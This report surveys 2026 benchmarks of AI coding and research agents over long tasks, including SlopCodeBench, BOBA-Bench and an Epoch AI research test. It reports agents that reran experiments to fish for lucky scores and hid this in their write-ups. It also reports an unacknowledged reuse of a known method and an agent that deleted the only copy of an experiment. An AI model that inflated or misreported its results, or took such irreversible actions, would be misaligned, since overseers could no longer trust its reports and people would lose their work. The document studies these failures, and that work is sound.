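These scores are a poor guide to how current models would do, given what happened on ARC-AGI-3 between March and September 2026. UltraHorizon's rules also stay the same throughout a run. An agent has to correct its own beliefs about them, but it never has to deal with a user who replaces one rule with another.

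### Inventing a method

Games react to every move, so an agent can test a guess immediately. Feedback in research is often slower and noisier. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested whether agents can invent a method without a recipe. Each agent had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to develop a new technique for improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared the agents' techniques with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The two models in the main test had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access.

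GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over a strong existing method when the methods were compared after similar amounts of time. A more generous comparison puts the figure at 35%, but it doesn't account for how considerably Sol's technique slowed training. Even Sol's gain seems to have come from methods it already had access to. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

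Both agents also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that they would get a good score by chance. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model) and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol did not mention its own reruns in its write-up.

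Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so they no longer had to invent the method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several unsuccessful experiments. Neither matched the original paper's results, and Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper. A lack of invention therefore can't fully explain the low scores of Sol and Fable 5, because the agents also had trouble carrying out a known idea.

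The comparison is also demanding because SDPO is a published success, chosen after the fact. Most human researchers with the same computing budget would probably not have matched it. The agents fell short of one good research result, but the test did not compare them with a typical researcher.

Agents have done much better at discovery in mathematics. Faisal mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in the field, that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The ARC Prize Foundation had argued in March that reasoning models succeed where they have good knowledge of the subject and get exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Checking a proof can provide such feedback, but a training experiment gives a score that varies by chance. An agent that reruns the experiment often enough can mistake a lucky score for progress, or present it as progress.

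Agents' results on ordinary office work also show that success in unfamiliar games doesn't transfer to everything. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave agents tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the marking criteria on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including the two in the title, which came out soon after the first study, met the standard expected of an employee.

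The main remaining difficulty is the third kind of transfer, to rules that differ from what the agent assumed, mainly when nothing in the results exposes the mistake. Longer tasks are hard largely because of training and compounding errors. New environments are no longer a general barrier, at least when an agent can experiment easily and keep what it learns. An agent could probably learn the rowing club's new accounts program by trying it out. If it misreads the date column, however, the program it writes will run without an error and print a plausible list, and the agent may find the mistake only if it compares the list with a payment whose date somebody knows.

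## Extending one's own code as the specification grows: SlopCodeBench

ChainSWE places an agent in a project whose structure human programmers chose. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, start it in an empty folder instead. The agent writes a program to meet a first specification, then extends its own program each time a new specification arrives. ("Slop" is slang for low-quality AI output in large amounts.)

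The benchmark has 36 hand-written problems. Each has between three and eight specifications, called checkpoints, which makes 196 in total. If *x*<sub>i</sub> is the specification at checkpoint *i* and *y*<sub>i</sub> is the folder when the agent π has finished, then

*y*<sub>i</sub> = π(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *y*<sub>i−1</sub>)

The agent gets only the new specification and the folder, not the earlier conversation or specifications. To find out what the program is already supposed to do, it has to read the code and any tests or notes it left in the folder. It can't ask questions, and it never sees the tests that decide whether it has succeeded.

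The specifications describe only the program's outward behaviour, such as its commands and output format. The agent chooses how to organise the code into functions and files at the first checkpoint, and has to extend or replace that structure at the later ones.

### A code-search program in five checkpoints

One problem, which the benchmark's makers rate as easy, asks for a program that searches source code.

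1. The program reads a folder of Python files and a list of rules, and prints the position of every match. A rule is either an exact piece of text or a regular expression, a formula for text such as "any number followed by a comma".
2. It must also search JavaScript and C++.
3. It must accept rules about the structure of code. The rule `print($X)` should match any call to `print` and report what stood in the place of `$X`.
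4. It must find elements by type, such as all text strings, and make automatic corrections.
5. It must also handle Go, Rust and Java.

At the first checkpoint, a program can treat every file as a string of characters and print matches as it finds them. This no longer works at the third checkpoint, because a structural rule requires a parser for each language and returns extra information. If the agent has separated the code that finds matches from the code that reports them, it can add another finder without changing the rest. Otherwise it has to reorganise the program or add a second code path. Code that assumes a particular language causes similar problems at checkpoints 2 and 5.

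Agents often add a separate code path rather than extend the existing one. Orlanski's *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers* examines the code GPT-5.2-Codex wrote at checkpoint 3. A single function of more than 140 lines handles every type of rule and assembles the output record in four separate places, so any later change to the output format has to be made four times. GPT-5.3 Codex started with a better design at checkpoint 1, passing both types of match through a shared interface and assembling the record once. But Orlanski found that at checkpoint 3 it bypassed that interface for structural rules instead of extending it.

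Orlanski reported that in the first trials, which used models from late 2025, almost every agent passed the first two checkpoints of this problem and none passed any of the other three.

### Strict, isolated and core success

The core tests for a checkpoint cover behaviour that the specification states or shows in an example. Other tests cover error handling and cases that the agent has to anticipate. Regression tests are all the tests from earlier checkpoints, which the program must still pass.

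An agent achieves core success at a checkpoint if its program passes the core tests, and isolated success if the program passes every test written for that checkpoint. Strict success requires passing the regression tests as well.

Suppose the rowing club's program does everything in its first specification but crashes when the bank file is empty, and a hidden test checks for this. The first checkpoint counts only as a core success. If the agent adds the printed list perfectly at the second checkpoint but doesn't notice the crash, that checkpoint is a core and isolated success but a strict failure. Every later checkpoint is also a strict failure until the agent happens to fix the crash.

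### Erosion and verbosity

The benchmark also measures the code itself. Its first measure, erosion, uses cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. This equals the number of points at which the function branches, plus one. Each function *f* has a mass that depends on its complexity and its number of lines, leaving out blank lines and comments:

mass(*f*) = complexity(*f*) × √lines(*f*)

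Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that lies in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has two functions. The first has a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, so its mass is 20 × √100 = 200. The second has a complexity of 5 and 16 lines, so its mass is 5 × √16 = 20. Only the first is above the threshold, so erosion is 200/220, or about 0.91.

Splitting the first function into three, with complexities of 8, 7 and 7, would reduce erosion to zero without changing the number of branches in the program. This is because erosion measures how concentrated the complexity is rather than the total amount.

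Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code in the program or match one of 137 patterns that the researchers consider wasteful, such as naming a value that the program uses only once. If 20 lines in a 100-line program match a pattern and 15 are duplicates, with 5 lines in both groups, verbosity is 0.30.

### How the programs changed

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, and none solved every checkpoint of any problem. GPT-5.5 had the highest strict success rate, at 14.8% (29 of 196 checkpoints). Those 29 checkpoints came from 18 of the 36 problems, an average of 1.6 in each of those 18. Opus 4.6 had the highest core success rate, at 67.3%.

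Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 at the start to 23.7 at the end. In the forge problem, the main function written by Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced a standard tool for reading command options with its own code, which handled each of seven options in two nearly identical branches.

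Core success also fell as the problems progressed, from 64.6% of first checkpoints to 35.5% of last ones. The agents' own code may have held them back, or the later specifications may be harder. SlopCodeBench can't separate these explanations because it has no run that starts a later checkpoint from a good solution, whereas ChainSWE and EvoCode-Bench can compare the same task started from clean code and from the agent's code.

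For comparison with human code, the researchers computed both measures for 473 open-source Python projects, using up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each project's history.

| | Agents | Human projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Mean verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
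| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

The difference in level between the agents' code and the human code is large, and it hardly depends on how popular the human projects are. The difference in speed is less certain because a step is a checkpoint for the agents but a sampled commit for the people. A checkpoint usually adds a whole group of features, while a commit may change a few lines, although two sampled commits can also be months apart. The agents also wrote small tools from scratch, whereas most of the human projects had been maintained for years, and nobody asked human programmers to write the same 36 programs.

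A high verbosity score doesn't always indicate carelessness either. The machine-learning library transformers scores 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

### Asking for cleaner code

The standard prompt told the agents only to implement the specification and keep track of the libraries they used. Orlanski and colleagues also tried two other prompts. An "anti-slop" prompt warned against oversized functions, heavy nesting and needless checks, and the other required the agents to plan before coding.

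Both prompts led to cleaner programs from the start. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But the code still got worse from checkpoint to checkpoint, at about the same rate as without the prompts. Only GPT-5.4, using the anti-slop prompt, ended with cleaner code than it began with. The prompts also raised costs by about 12% and did not help the agents solve more checkpoints. GPT-5.5's strict successes fell from 29 checkpoints to 18 with the anti-slop prompt and to 16 with the planning prompt, though GPT-5.3 Codex did equally well with and without the anti-slop prompt.

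Measuring the code as the agent works helps much more than giving the agent advice at the start. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026), the harness measured the code after each turn in which the agent changed it, listed the changed functions with a complexity above 6, and asked the agent to simplify them. A control group got the same general advice at the same moments, but no measurements. The experiment used 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems and four models: GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, and the Flash versions of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1.

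In the control group, final erosion ranged from 0.05 for Haiku to 0.70 for Luna. With the measurements, erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint for all four models. So a small addition to the harness can prevent erosion from building up.

However, much of the improvement came from splitting functions. When Chapados and colleagues recalculated erosion as if every function with only one caller were part of that caller, only 8% to 18% of the difference remained for the three models other than Haiku. Some of the simplification was real, since the number of branches in those models' programs also fell by 14% to 21%.

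### Whether eroded code causes the failures

In the experiment by Chapados and colleagues, removing erosion made no detectable difference to how many tests agents passed. The share of hidden tests passed at the last checkpoint rose by 0.3 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to +1.8. If erosion made programs harder for agents to extend, removing it should have helped them pass more tests. The researchers suggest that the programs may have been too small for structure to matter much, and a benefit could still appear in larger ones.

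The original results fit this. Across runs, erosion at one checkpoint had almost no correlation with the next checkpoint's pass rate (−0.018) and a somewhat stronger correlation with its cost (0.167). The number of lines of code predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in another way in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They removed functions from existing projects, had agents rewrite them until the existing tests passed, and then gave the agents a further task. Agents usually did worse when they built on the rewritten functions than on the human originals, by up to 13.1 percentage points. When only one version led to success, the complexity and verbosity of the rewritten functions did not predict which one it would be. Changes to how the code checked its input or handled errors were a better predictor,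 raising the odds that only the human version would lead to success by a factor of 1.83. For example, a tidy function that returns an empty value where the original reported an error can still cause problems in code that later depends on it.

Another likely cause is unfixed errors. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, gave agents chains of three tasks in real projects and ran each later task twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from the agent's own. Starting from their own code lowered the agents' success rate on the new tasks by 5.6 percentage points, or by 14.0 points when all earlier tests also had to pass. Two-thirds of the agent-written starting points already failed some earlier test, and only 1.9% of the tasks built on those ended with every test passing. The disadvantage disappeared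 when the inherited code had passed all the earlier tests.

Erosion and verbosity may still matter to a person who has to read the code, but there is little evidence so far that they explain why agents fail.

### Newer models

Snorkel AI, a company that helps fund the benchmark, keeps a leaderboard on its *SlopCode Bench* page. On 21 November 2026, the leaderboard listed 34 runs of older and newer models but did not yet include Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The table shows a selection of these runs, with each newer model at the effort setting that gave its best result.

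| Model | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 17.3% | 57.7% | 0.70 | 0.43 | $2.53 |
| Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 | $3.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 | 0.38 | $3.84 |
| Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
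| Opus 5.5 | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |

GPT-6 Astra leads on strict success with 32 checkpoints, three more than GPT-5.5. At medium effort, Astra ties with GPT-5.5. Since the paper, the best isolated result has risen by eight checkpoints, from 55 to 63, and the best core result by 13, from 132 to 145. Strict success has gained the fewest checkpoints, but it started lowest, and its growth of roughly 10% is about the same as that of core success. A gain of three checkpoints could also be due to chance.

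Erosion shows no clear trend. GPT-6 Sol at medium effort has the highest erosion on the leaderboard, 0.79. Higher effort made Opus 5.5's code cleaner, lowering erosion from 0.70 to 0.50, but it quadrupled the cost, and the agent solved slightly fewer checkpoints by all three measures.

Astra's verbosity of 0.16 is below the average for the human projects, but I would not rely on this number. The same leaderboard lists 83% of Astra's lines as matching a wasteful pattern. Verbosity counts both those lines and duplicated lines, so it should be at least 0.83 if both columns follow their stated definitions.

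### What a failed checkpoint means

A strict failure can be very small. In a problem about simulating digital circuits, GPT-5.3 Codex passed 554 of 557 tests at the last checkpoint and Opus 4.6 passed 553, so both count as failures. In another problem, about a server that runs commands, Opus 4.6's code wrongly rejected one kind of file content at checkpoint 3. Orlanski compared the two models and found that this error left Opus 4.6 seven tests behind GPT-5.3 Codex, with the same gap at checkpoint 5. The smaller models in Chapados and colleagues' control group also produced programs that mostly worked, passing between 67% and 78% of the hidden tests at the last checkpoint.

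The scoring rule alone could produce a strict rate as low as the one observed. Suppose an agent achieves isolated success at 28% of checkpoints, as GPT-5.5 did, that these successes are independent, and that strict success requires isolated success at every checkpoint so far. The agent would then achieve strict success at about 8% of the checkpoints in a five-checkpoint problem. GPT-5.5's actual rate was nearly twice that, presumably because its successes cluster in the early checkpoints and the easier problems. The strict rate is still the right measure for someone who needs the entire program to work, but it doesn't show whether one bug persisted for five checkpoints or more of the program broke at each one.

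Hidden tests account for a larger share of the failures. GPT-5.5 achieved core success at 131 checkpoints but isolated success at 55. At the other 76, more than a third of all checkpoints, the program did what the specification stated or showed but failed a further test. Orlanski and colleagues regard anticipating such cases as part of the skill, and they checked that the tests matched the specifications. But no human programmers attempted the problems, so it is unclear how many of these cases a careful person would have foreseen. In ordinary work, a programmer could also ask about cases the specification left unclear. The researchers dropped candidate problems that leading agents could solve in one go, which makes low scores more likely.

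The benchmark gives the agent less information than most harnesses would. The agent never sees the earlier specifications again, so it can't always tell whether an odd feature of its program is required or accidental. A harness could keep the old specifications in the folder, but Orlanski and colleagues don't report a run like this, so we don't know how many regressions it would prevent.

Finally, the specifications mostly add requirements. Every test from an earlier checkpoint still applies at later ones, so little can be withdrawn. New requirements can still conflict with old behaviour. In a problem about scheduled backups, checkpoint 3 introduces a destination for each backup. GPT-5.3 Codex made the destination compulsory, which broke 28 earlier tests whose schedules had none. Opus 4.6 kept the old schedules working but left out the new check. A better program would have treated the two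 cases differently. Extending code this way is hard, but in one respect it is easier than the treasurer's project, where the agent had to take the emails out again and keep everything else.

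## Twenty requests in a row without feedback: BOBA-Bench

SlopCodeBench does not establish how much agents' own code holds them back. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, compared agents' success on later requests when they started from the developers' code, from their own code after it had passed hidden tests, and from their own code with an undetected mistake in it. They conclude that undetected mistakes cause most of the drop in success, and that the agents' code is otherwise nearly as good to build on as the developers'.

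### How a chain works

BOBA-Bench has 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request corresponds to a point where the developers changed the program and its tests together. A language model wrote each specification from the developers' new tests, without seeing their code, and three other models had to agree that the specification gave enough information. The developers' own changes pass all the tests at every point in every chain, so each request has at least one solution. A typical specification is about 500 words long, and the developers' change typically touched 73 lines.

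The agent gets one specification and the project's files, and submits its work when it thinks the job is done. A separate program then runs hidden tests for that request, all earlier requests and the project's original behaviour, but the agent never learns the result. The next specification comes in a new conversation. There the agent can see the files as it left them and the project's record of saved changes, but it cannot see the earlier specifications and is not told that the requests form a series.

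A silent miss is a submission that the agent hands in as complete but that fails the tests for its own request. A submission can also cause a regression by breaking something that worked before. Later requirements sometimes replace earlier ones, as they did for the treasurer. By the end of a chain, about a quarter of the tests from earlier requests no longer apply because the developers changed the behaviour, so the grader ignores them.

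One chain comes from cleo, a library for writing command-line programs. Request 8 is to add three labels, which programmers call decorators, that can be attached to a function: "command", "argument" and "option". A function that has only an "argument" or an "option" label should still become a command. GPT-5.6 Sol built this correctly. Request 9 is to make the labels work together on one function, and it doesn't mention functions with a single label. In its new conversation, the agent looked for earlier behaviour to preserve, saw that the labels had been added only one saved change earlier, and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It redesigned the labels so that the new feature worked, but a single label no longer turned a function into a command, and two tests from request 8 failed for the rest of the chain. Four of the other nine models broke the same two tests.

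### Five settings

Cuadron and Gupta use five settings to separate who wrote the code from whether anyone had checked it:

- In the autonomous setting, the agent works through all 20 requests without feedback.
- In the agent-code and human-code setting, the agent gets a later request in a project where all the earlier requests have passed their tests. Either the agent wrote the earlier code, with retries until it passed, or the developers did.
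- In silent continuation, the agent gets the next request after a silent miss, as if nothing were wrong. Only the new request's own tests count.
- In the verified setting, the agent learns that its work failed and gets one chance to repair it before the next request.
- In the review setting, a model accepts or rejects a finished piece of work without knowing who wrote it.

### What the scores count

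In the autonomous setting, ten models, the newest from September 2026, attempted every chain eight times. On average, 51% of attempts ended with a project that passed every test. Between 39% and 40% met the strict measure, which also requires that each request passed when the agent submitted it and that no passing test broke, even temporarily.

| Model | Requests complete within chains | Chain complete at the end | Chain complete, strict | Attempts with a regression |
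| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.0% | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.8% | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.2% | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73.2% | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 73.0% | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73.9% | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.2% | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.8% | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% |
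| Kimi K3 | 68.8% | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% |

The paper's abstract contrasts the 51% with a 95% success rate on requests taken one at a time. An agent with a 95% chance of completing each of 20 independent requests would complete all of them only 36% of the time, which is below the 51%. The contrast therefore doesn't show that mistakes in one request harm the next.

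For the 66% to 84% in the table, a request inside a chain counts as complete only if the agent has also repaired any failures left over from earlier requests. An early failure that the agent never fixes therefore normally makes every later request count as incomplete too, as with strict success in SlopCodeBench. Agents introduced a new failure at only 8.6% of requests.

The strict scores are close to what a constant failure rate per request would produce. Depending on the model, roughly 3% to 6% of requests failed when every earlier request in the chain had succeeded. Over 20 requests, a 3% failure rate would leave 54% of chains flawless (0.97<sup>20</sup>), and a 6% rate would leave 29% (0.94<sup>20</sup>). The prediction from each model's own rate exceeds its strict score on the first attempts by at most 2.9 points.

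That fit doesn't mean every request carried the same risk. On the first attempt, 46 of the chains were completed by all ten models and 44 by none. When two models both failed in a chain, their first failures came at the same request 45% of the time, compared with the 5% expected if the positions were independent. Several models also failed more often later in the chain. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate rose from 3.3% in the first five requests to 6.7% in the last five. Later requests may be harder, and by then the model also has more earlier work to break.

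Faulty tests may have caused some of the failures. A model that re-examined doubtful cases attributed 795 of 4,787 failures to the tests, usually because a test required more than the specification did or conflicted with it. No person has yet reviewed the specifications. But for nearly all of the doubtful requests, at least one model passed on another attempt, so few were impossible.

The final-state scores are higher than the strict ones because a chain can recover from a mistake. Of 1,697 first attempts that went wrong somewhere, 360 passed every test at the end. When agents fixed a mistake, they usually did so within one or two requests. A mistake can also stop mattering because a later request replaces the requirement it violated. But only 27% of the tests that failed at some point ever passed again.

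### Missed mistakes or bad code

When all the earlier code had passed its tests, who had written it made little difference to success on the next request. Across 11 models, the success rate was between 3.6 points lower and 0.8 points higher on the agent's code than on the developers'. Pan and colleagues found much the same.

This comparison favours the agents' code, though. An agent could retry each request until its work passed the hidden tests, and each model failed to produce an accepted starting point for 40 to 64 projects. The result shows that agents can write code that is easy to extend, but it doesn't show that code from their ordinary first attempts is as easy to extend, even setting aside its mistakes.

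Silent continuation shows what happens after an agent fails a request. Cuadron and Gupta ran it on five models and compared the results with the usual failure rate after a request that passed. For three of the models, they also had the agent attempt the same next requests starting from the developers' code.

| Share of next requests that failed | Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
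| After a request that passed | 3.8% | 4.3% | 9.6% |
| After a silent miss | 21.8% | 28.5% | 25.0% |
| Same requests as after the miss, on the developers' code | 13.1% | 13.5% | 5.6% |

The difference between the first two rows exaggerates the harm of a missed mistake, because the requests that follow a miss tend to be harder. The bottom row corrects for this by comparing results on the same requests. There, a missed mistake raised the failure rate by 9 points for Fable 5, 15 for Astra and 19 for Kimi K3, which roughly doubles it for the first two and more than quadruples it for Kimi K3. Fable 5's increase could be due to chance. Checked agent code raises the failure rate by at most 4 points compared with human code, so increases this large are unlikely to be explained only by an agent having written the code.

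It is less clear that the agents failed because they built directly on the mistake, as the paper's title implies. If they had, the harm should be smaller when the next request doesn't touch the faulty code. In those cases, the increases were 26 points for Fable 5, 21 for Astra and 14 for Kimi K3. The samples are small and the estimates very uncertain, but they don't show the expected reduction. A miss may instead indicate that the agent has misunderstood the project more generally, or that its code has other weaknesses the tests haven't yet exposed.

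### Why agents don't notice

The agents ran tests in 97% of requests. Submissions that followed a clean test run were faulty 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% of all submissions, so a clean run was almost no help in predicting whether the hidden tests would pass.

For instance, an agent that wrongly thinks juniors pay the full fee will write a test that expects the full fee, and the test will pass.

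*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can write reliable checks from a specification, using 291 single requirements from 13 real projects. For each, the agent saw the requirement, the project and a reference implementation, and was told to treat the requirement as the standard. Its checks should reject versions that violate the requirement and accept all versions that satisfy it, even those that differ from the reference in other respects.

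One requirement concerns astropy, an astronomy library that lets users choose a default cosmology. The library should raise an error if the user supplies anything other than a name, a cosmology object or an empty value. The faulty version also accepts numbers, and astropy's own tests didn't catch this. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote checks that rejected the faulty version and accepted correct ones.

The four agents managed this for 45% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) to 63% (GLM-5.3) of the requirements. They caught 65% to 82% of the violations, but on 15% to 27% of the tasks their checks rejected a correct version because they tested for something that wasn't required.

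On 100 of the tasks, Zhong and colleagues also showed the agents the faulty version as the reference, which resembles the situation of an agent testing its work after making a mistake. The share of tasks with reliable checks fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 caught the violation on 33% of the tasks, down from 66%, and its checks rejected the correct version on 31%, up from 4%. When its checks conflicted with the faulty code, it usually treated the checks as wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol usually treated the code as wrong and still caught 78% of the violations, but it also rejected more correct versions. These rates would probably be better for ordinary mistakes, since the researchers kept only violations that the projects' existing tests had missed.

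Having another agent review the work didn't solve the problem. In the review setting, Cuadron and Gupta paired faulty pieces of work with correct ones that the same model had written for the same request. Ten models, which could write and run tests, reviewed them and were right 53% of the time on average, barely better than chance. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the faulty work, while the three GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct work. The GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own faulty work, but only 37% to 52% of other models' faulty work.

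The 53% applies to an even mix of correct and faulty work, and the author of each faulty submission had already missed its faults. In ordinary use most submissions are correct, so a larger share of rejections would be mistaken. If 86 of 1,000 submissions were faulty, as in the autonomous runs, and Opus 5.5 reviewed them as it did in this experiment, it would reject about 20 of the faulty submissions and 71 of the correct ones. Only about one rejection in five would be justified.

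### Feedback from the surroundings

Agents can sometimes recover from a mistake they haven't noticed if something around them exposes it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs in which human annotators had marked the first mistake, if any. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught that mistake themselves in only about one run in seven.

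In software engineering, the agents' reasoning overlooked the first mistake in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time. In computer use, the paper's term for tasks in a command-line terminal, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. In software projects, a failing test often points to the fault and a passing one confirms the repair, while terminal tasks provide less feedback of this kind.

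This is plausible, but the two groups also differed in their tasks and agents, and the terminal tasks may have been harder. Rahman and colleagues present the contrast as directional because the samples are small. The contrast is compatible with BOBA-Bench, where agents also work on software but cannot see the tests that would expose a silent miss.

Checking the final result can't catch everything either. In one run that counted as solved, an agent ran out of disk space and cleared a large folder that held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their collection, 75% of them irreversible.

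They also tried to train a better reviewer. General-purpose models found the exact step of the first mistake in at most 27% of the failed software runs and 32% of the failed terminal runs. They trained a much smaller model, Scout, on the annotated runs and had it choose the best of several attempts at each task. This raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on a set of terminal tasks and from 75.6% to 78.0% on a set of software repairs. Choosing among several attempts is easier than judging whether a single one is correct, but the result suggests that training can make a model better at recognising faulty work.

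### "Verification failed"

Cuadron and Gupta wanted to know how little outside help would be enough. In the verified setting, if tests for any request so far are failing, the agent gets a new conversation containing the latest specification and a message that external verification has failed, without identifying the fault. The agent has one chance to repair it before the next request arrives.

Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 Sol to 22 points for GLM-5.3, which went from 46% to 69%. For seven of the ten models, the gain was too large to be due to chance. The share of newly failing tests that passed again after the next request ranged from 8% to 30% across models without the message, and from 28% to 60% with it.

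The repairs also did damage. The share of attempts in which a passing test began to fail rose by 3 to 9 points, from an average of about 35% to 41%. An agent that doesn't remember writing the code has to work out how it works and what is wrong with it, and may change parts that were fine.

To see what happens after a repair, the researchers used separate runs in which each agent kept one conversation throughout. After a successful repair, the next request failed 3% to 12% of the time, compared with 23% to 31% after an unsuccessful one. Part of this difference probably exists because agents repair the easier mistakes. Restarting the agent on the same code without the message didn't help, so the benefit came from learning that something was wrong.

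The message in these experiments was always true because it came from the hidden tests. People raise false alarms, so Cuadron and Gupta also had the software reject some correct work at random. In single-conversation runs with two GPT models, rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most 2 points, and rejecting half removed most of the gain. False alarms did more harm when the agent had to respond in a new conversation. Opus 5.5 completed 76% of a set of 100 chains with accurate messages, 69% with none, and 67% when the software also rejected half of its correct submissions.

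A person who tries out only the new feature would also miss faults that the hidden tests catch. In 38.5% of the cases where a chain first went wrong, the new feature passed all its tests and only earlier behaviour broke. If the treasurer asks for a printable list and checks the layout, a fault in last week's fee calculation can easily go unnoticed. When the treasurer does notice, a message that names the fault is much more useful than a bare rejection.

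### A new conversation every time

BOBA-Bench's main runs used mini-swe-agent, a simple harness in which the agent works through shell commands. To test whether a richer harness would help, Cuadron and Gupta ran four of the models on 58 chains in Codex and two other harnesses. None of the 12 combinations of model and harness completed more chains than the simple harness, and five did clearly worse. But every harness started afresh at each request, so the comparison covers their tools and instructions and doesn't show whether preserving information between requests would have helped.

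Memory may matter a great deal here. In the single-conversation runs, Fable 5 got every request right on the first try in 66% of chains, compared with 36% on the strict measure when each request started a new conversation. The figures were 52% and 36% for GPT-6 Astra, 48% and 33% for Kimi K3, and 44% and 33% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The size of the effect is uncertain because the runs weren't designed for this comparison, their settings differed in some respects, and the two measures may treat regressions differently. Still, the cleo example shows how memory could help. The agent was looking for earlier behaviour to preserve, and it would have known what that was if it had remembered the specification of request 8.

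The tests for earlier requests can serve a similar purpose. In one version of the comparison between agent code and human code, the agent could read and run those tests. The success rates of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the next requests then rose by 4 to 5 percentage points, whether an agent or a human had written the code. On the agents' own code, this eliminated more than half of the failures. The tests guard against regressions and show which names and conventions the project uses.

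Hiding the updated tests can mislead an agent. In the lkml library, request 2 removed the colon after a name in an output format, but the project's visible tests still required it. While working on request 4, Fable 5 saw those tests fail, mistook the failures for an old bug and put the colon back, which broke two requirements it had met earlier. Developers would normally have updated the visible tests along with the program.

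BOBA-Bench therefore shows how agents perform, mostly in small projects, without feedback or a record of earlier requests. Many real projects would give them at least the record. A chain's 20 specifications total only about 12,000 words on average, so a harness could easily supply the earlier ones. But Cuadron and Gupta don't report a run that adds only the earlier specifications, and neither do Orlanski and colleagues.

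## Long projects that agents have finished under supervision

Outside benchmarks, agents often have the test results and earlier specifications that BOBA-Bench withholds, and some have used them to finish projects far larger than a chain of 20 requests.

### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript software, and developers download it more than 22 million times a month. Until May 2026, its core was about 535,000 lines of Zig, a programming language that leaves memory management to the programmer. Mistakes in that code caused crashes and memory leaks, and the compiler for another language, Rust, would have rejected many of those mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated the whole program into Rust in 11 days with one engineer supervising. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December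 2025 and makes Claude Fable 5, the model that did much of the work.

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude deciding how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the decisions into a guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded the answers in a second file. After a trial on three files, they translated all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others compared it with the original and looked for errors, and a fourth made the corrections. Up to 64 agents worked in parallel.

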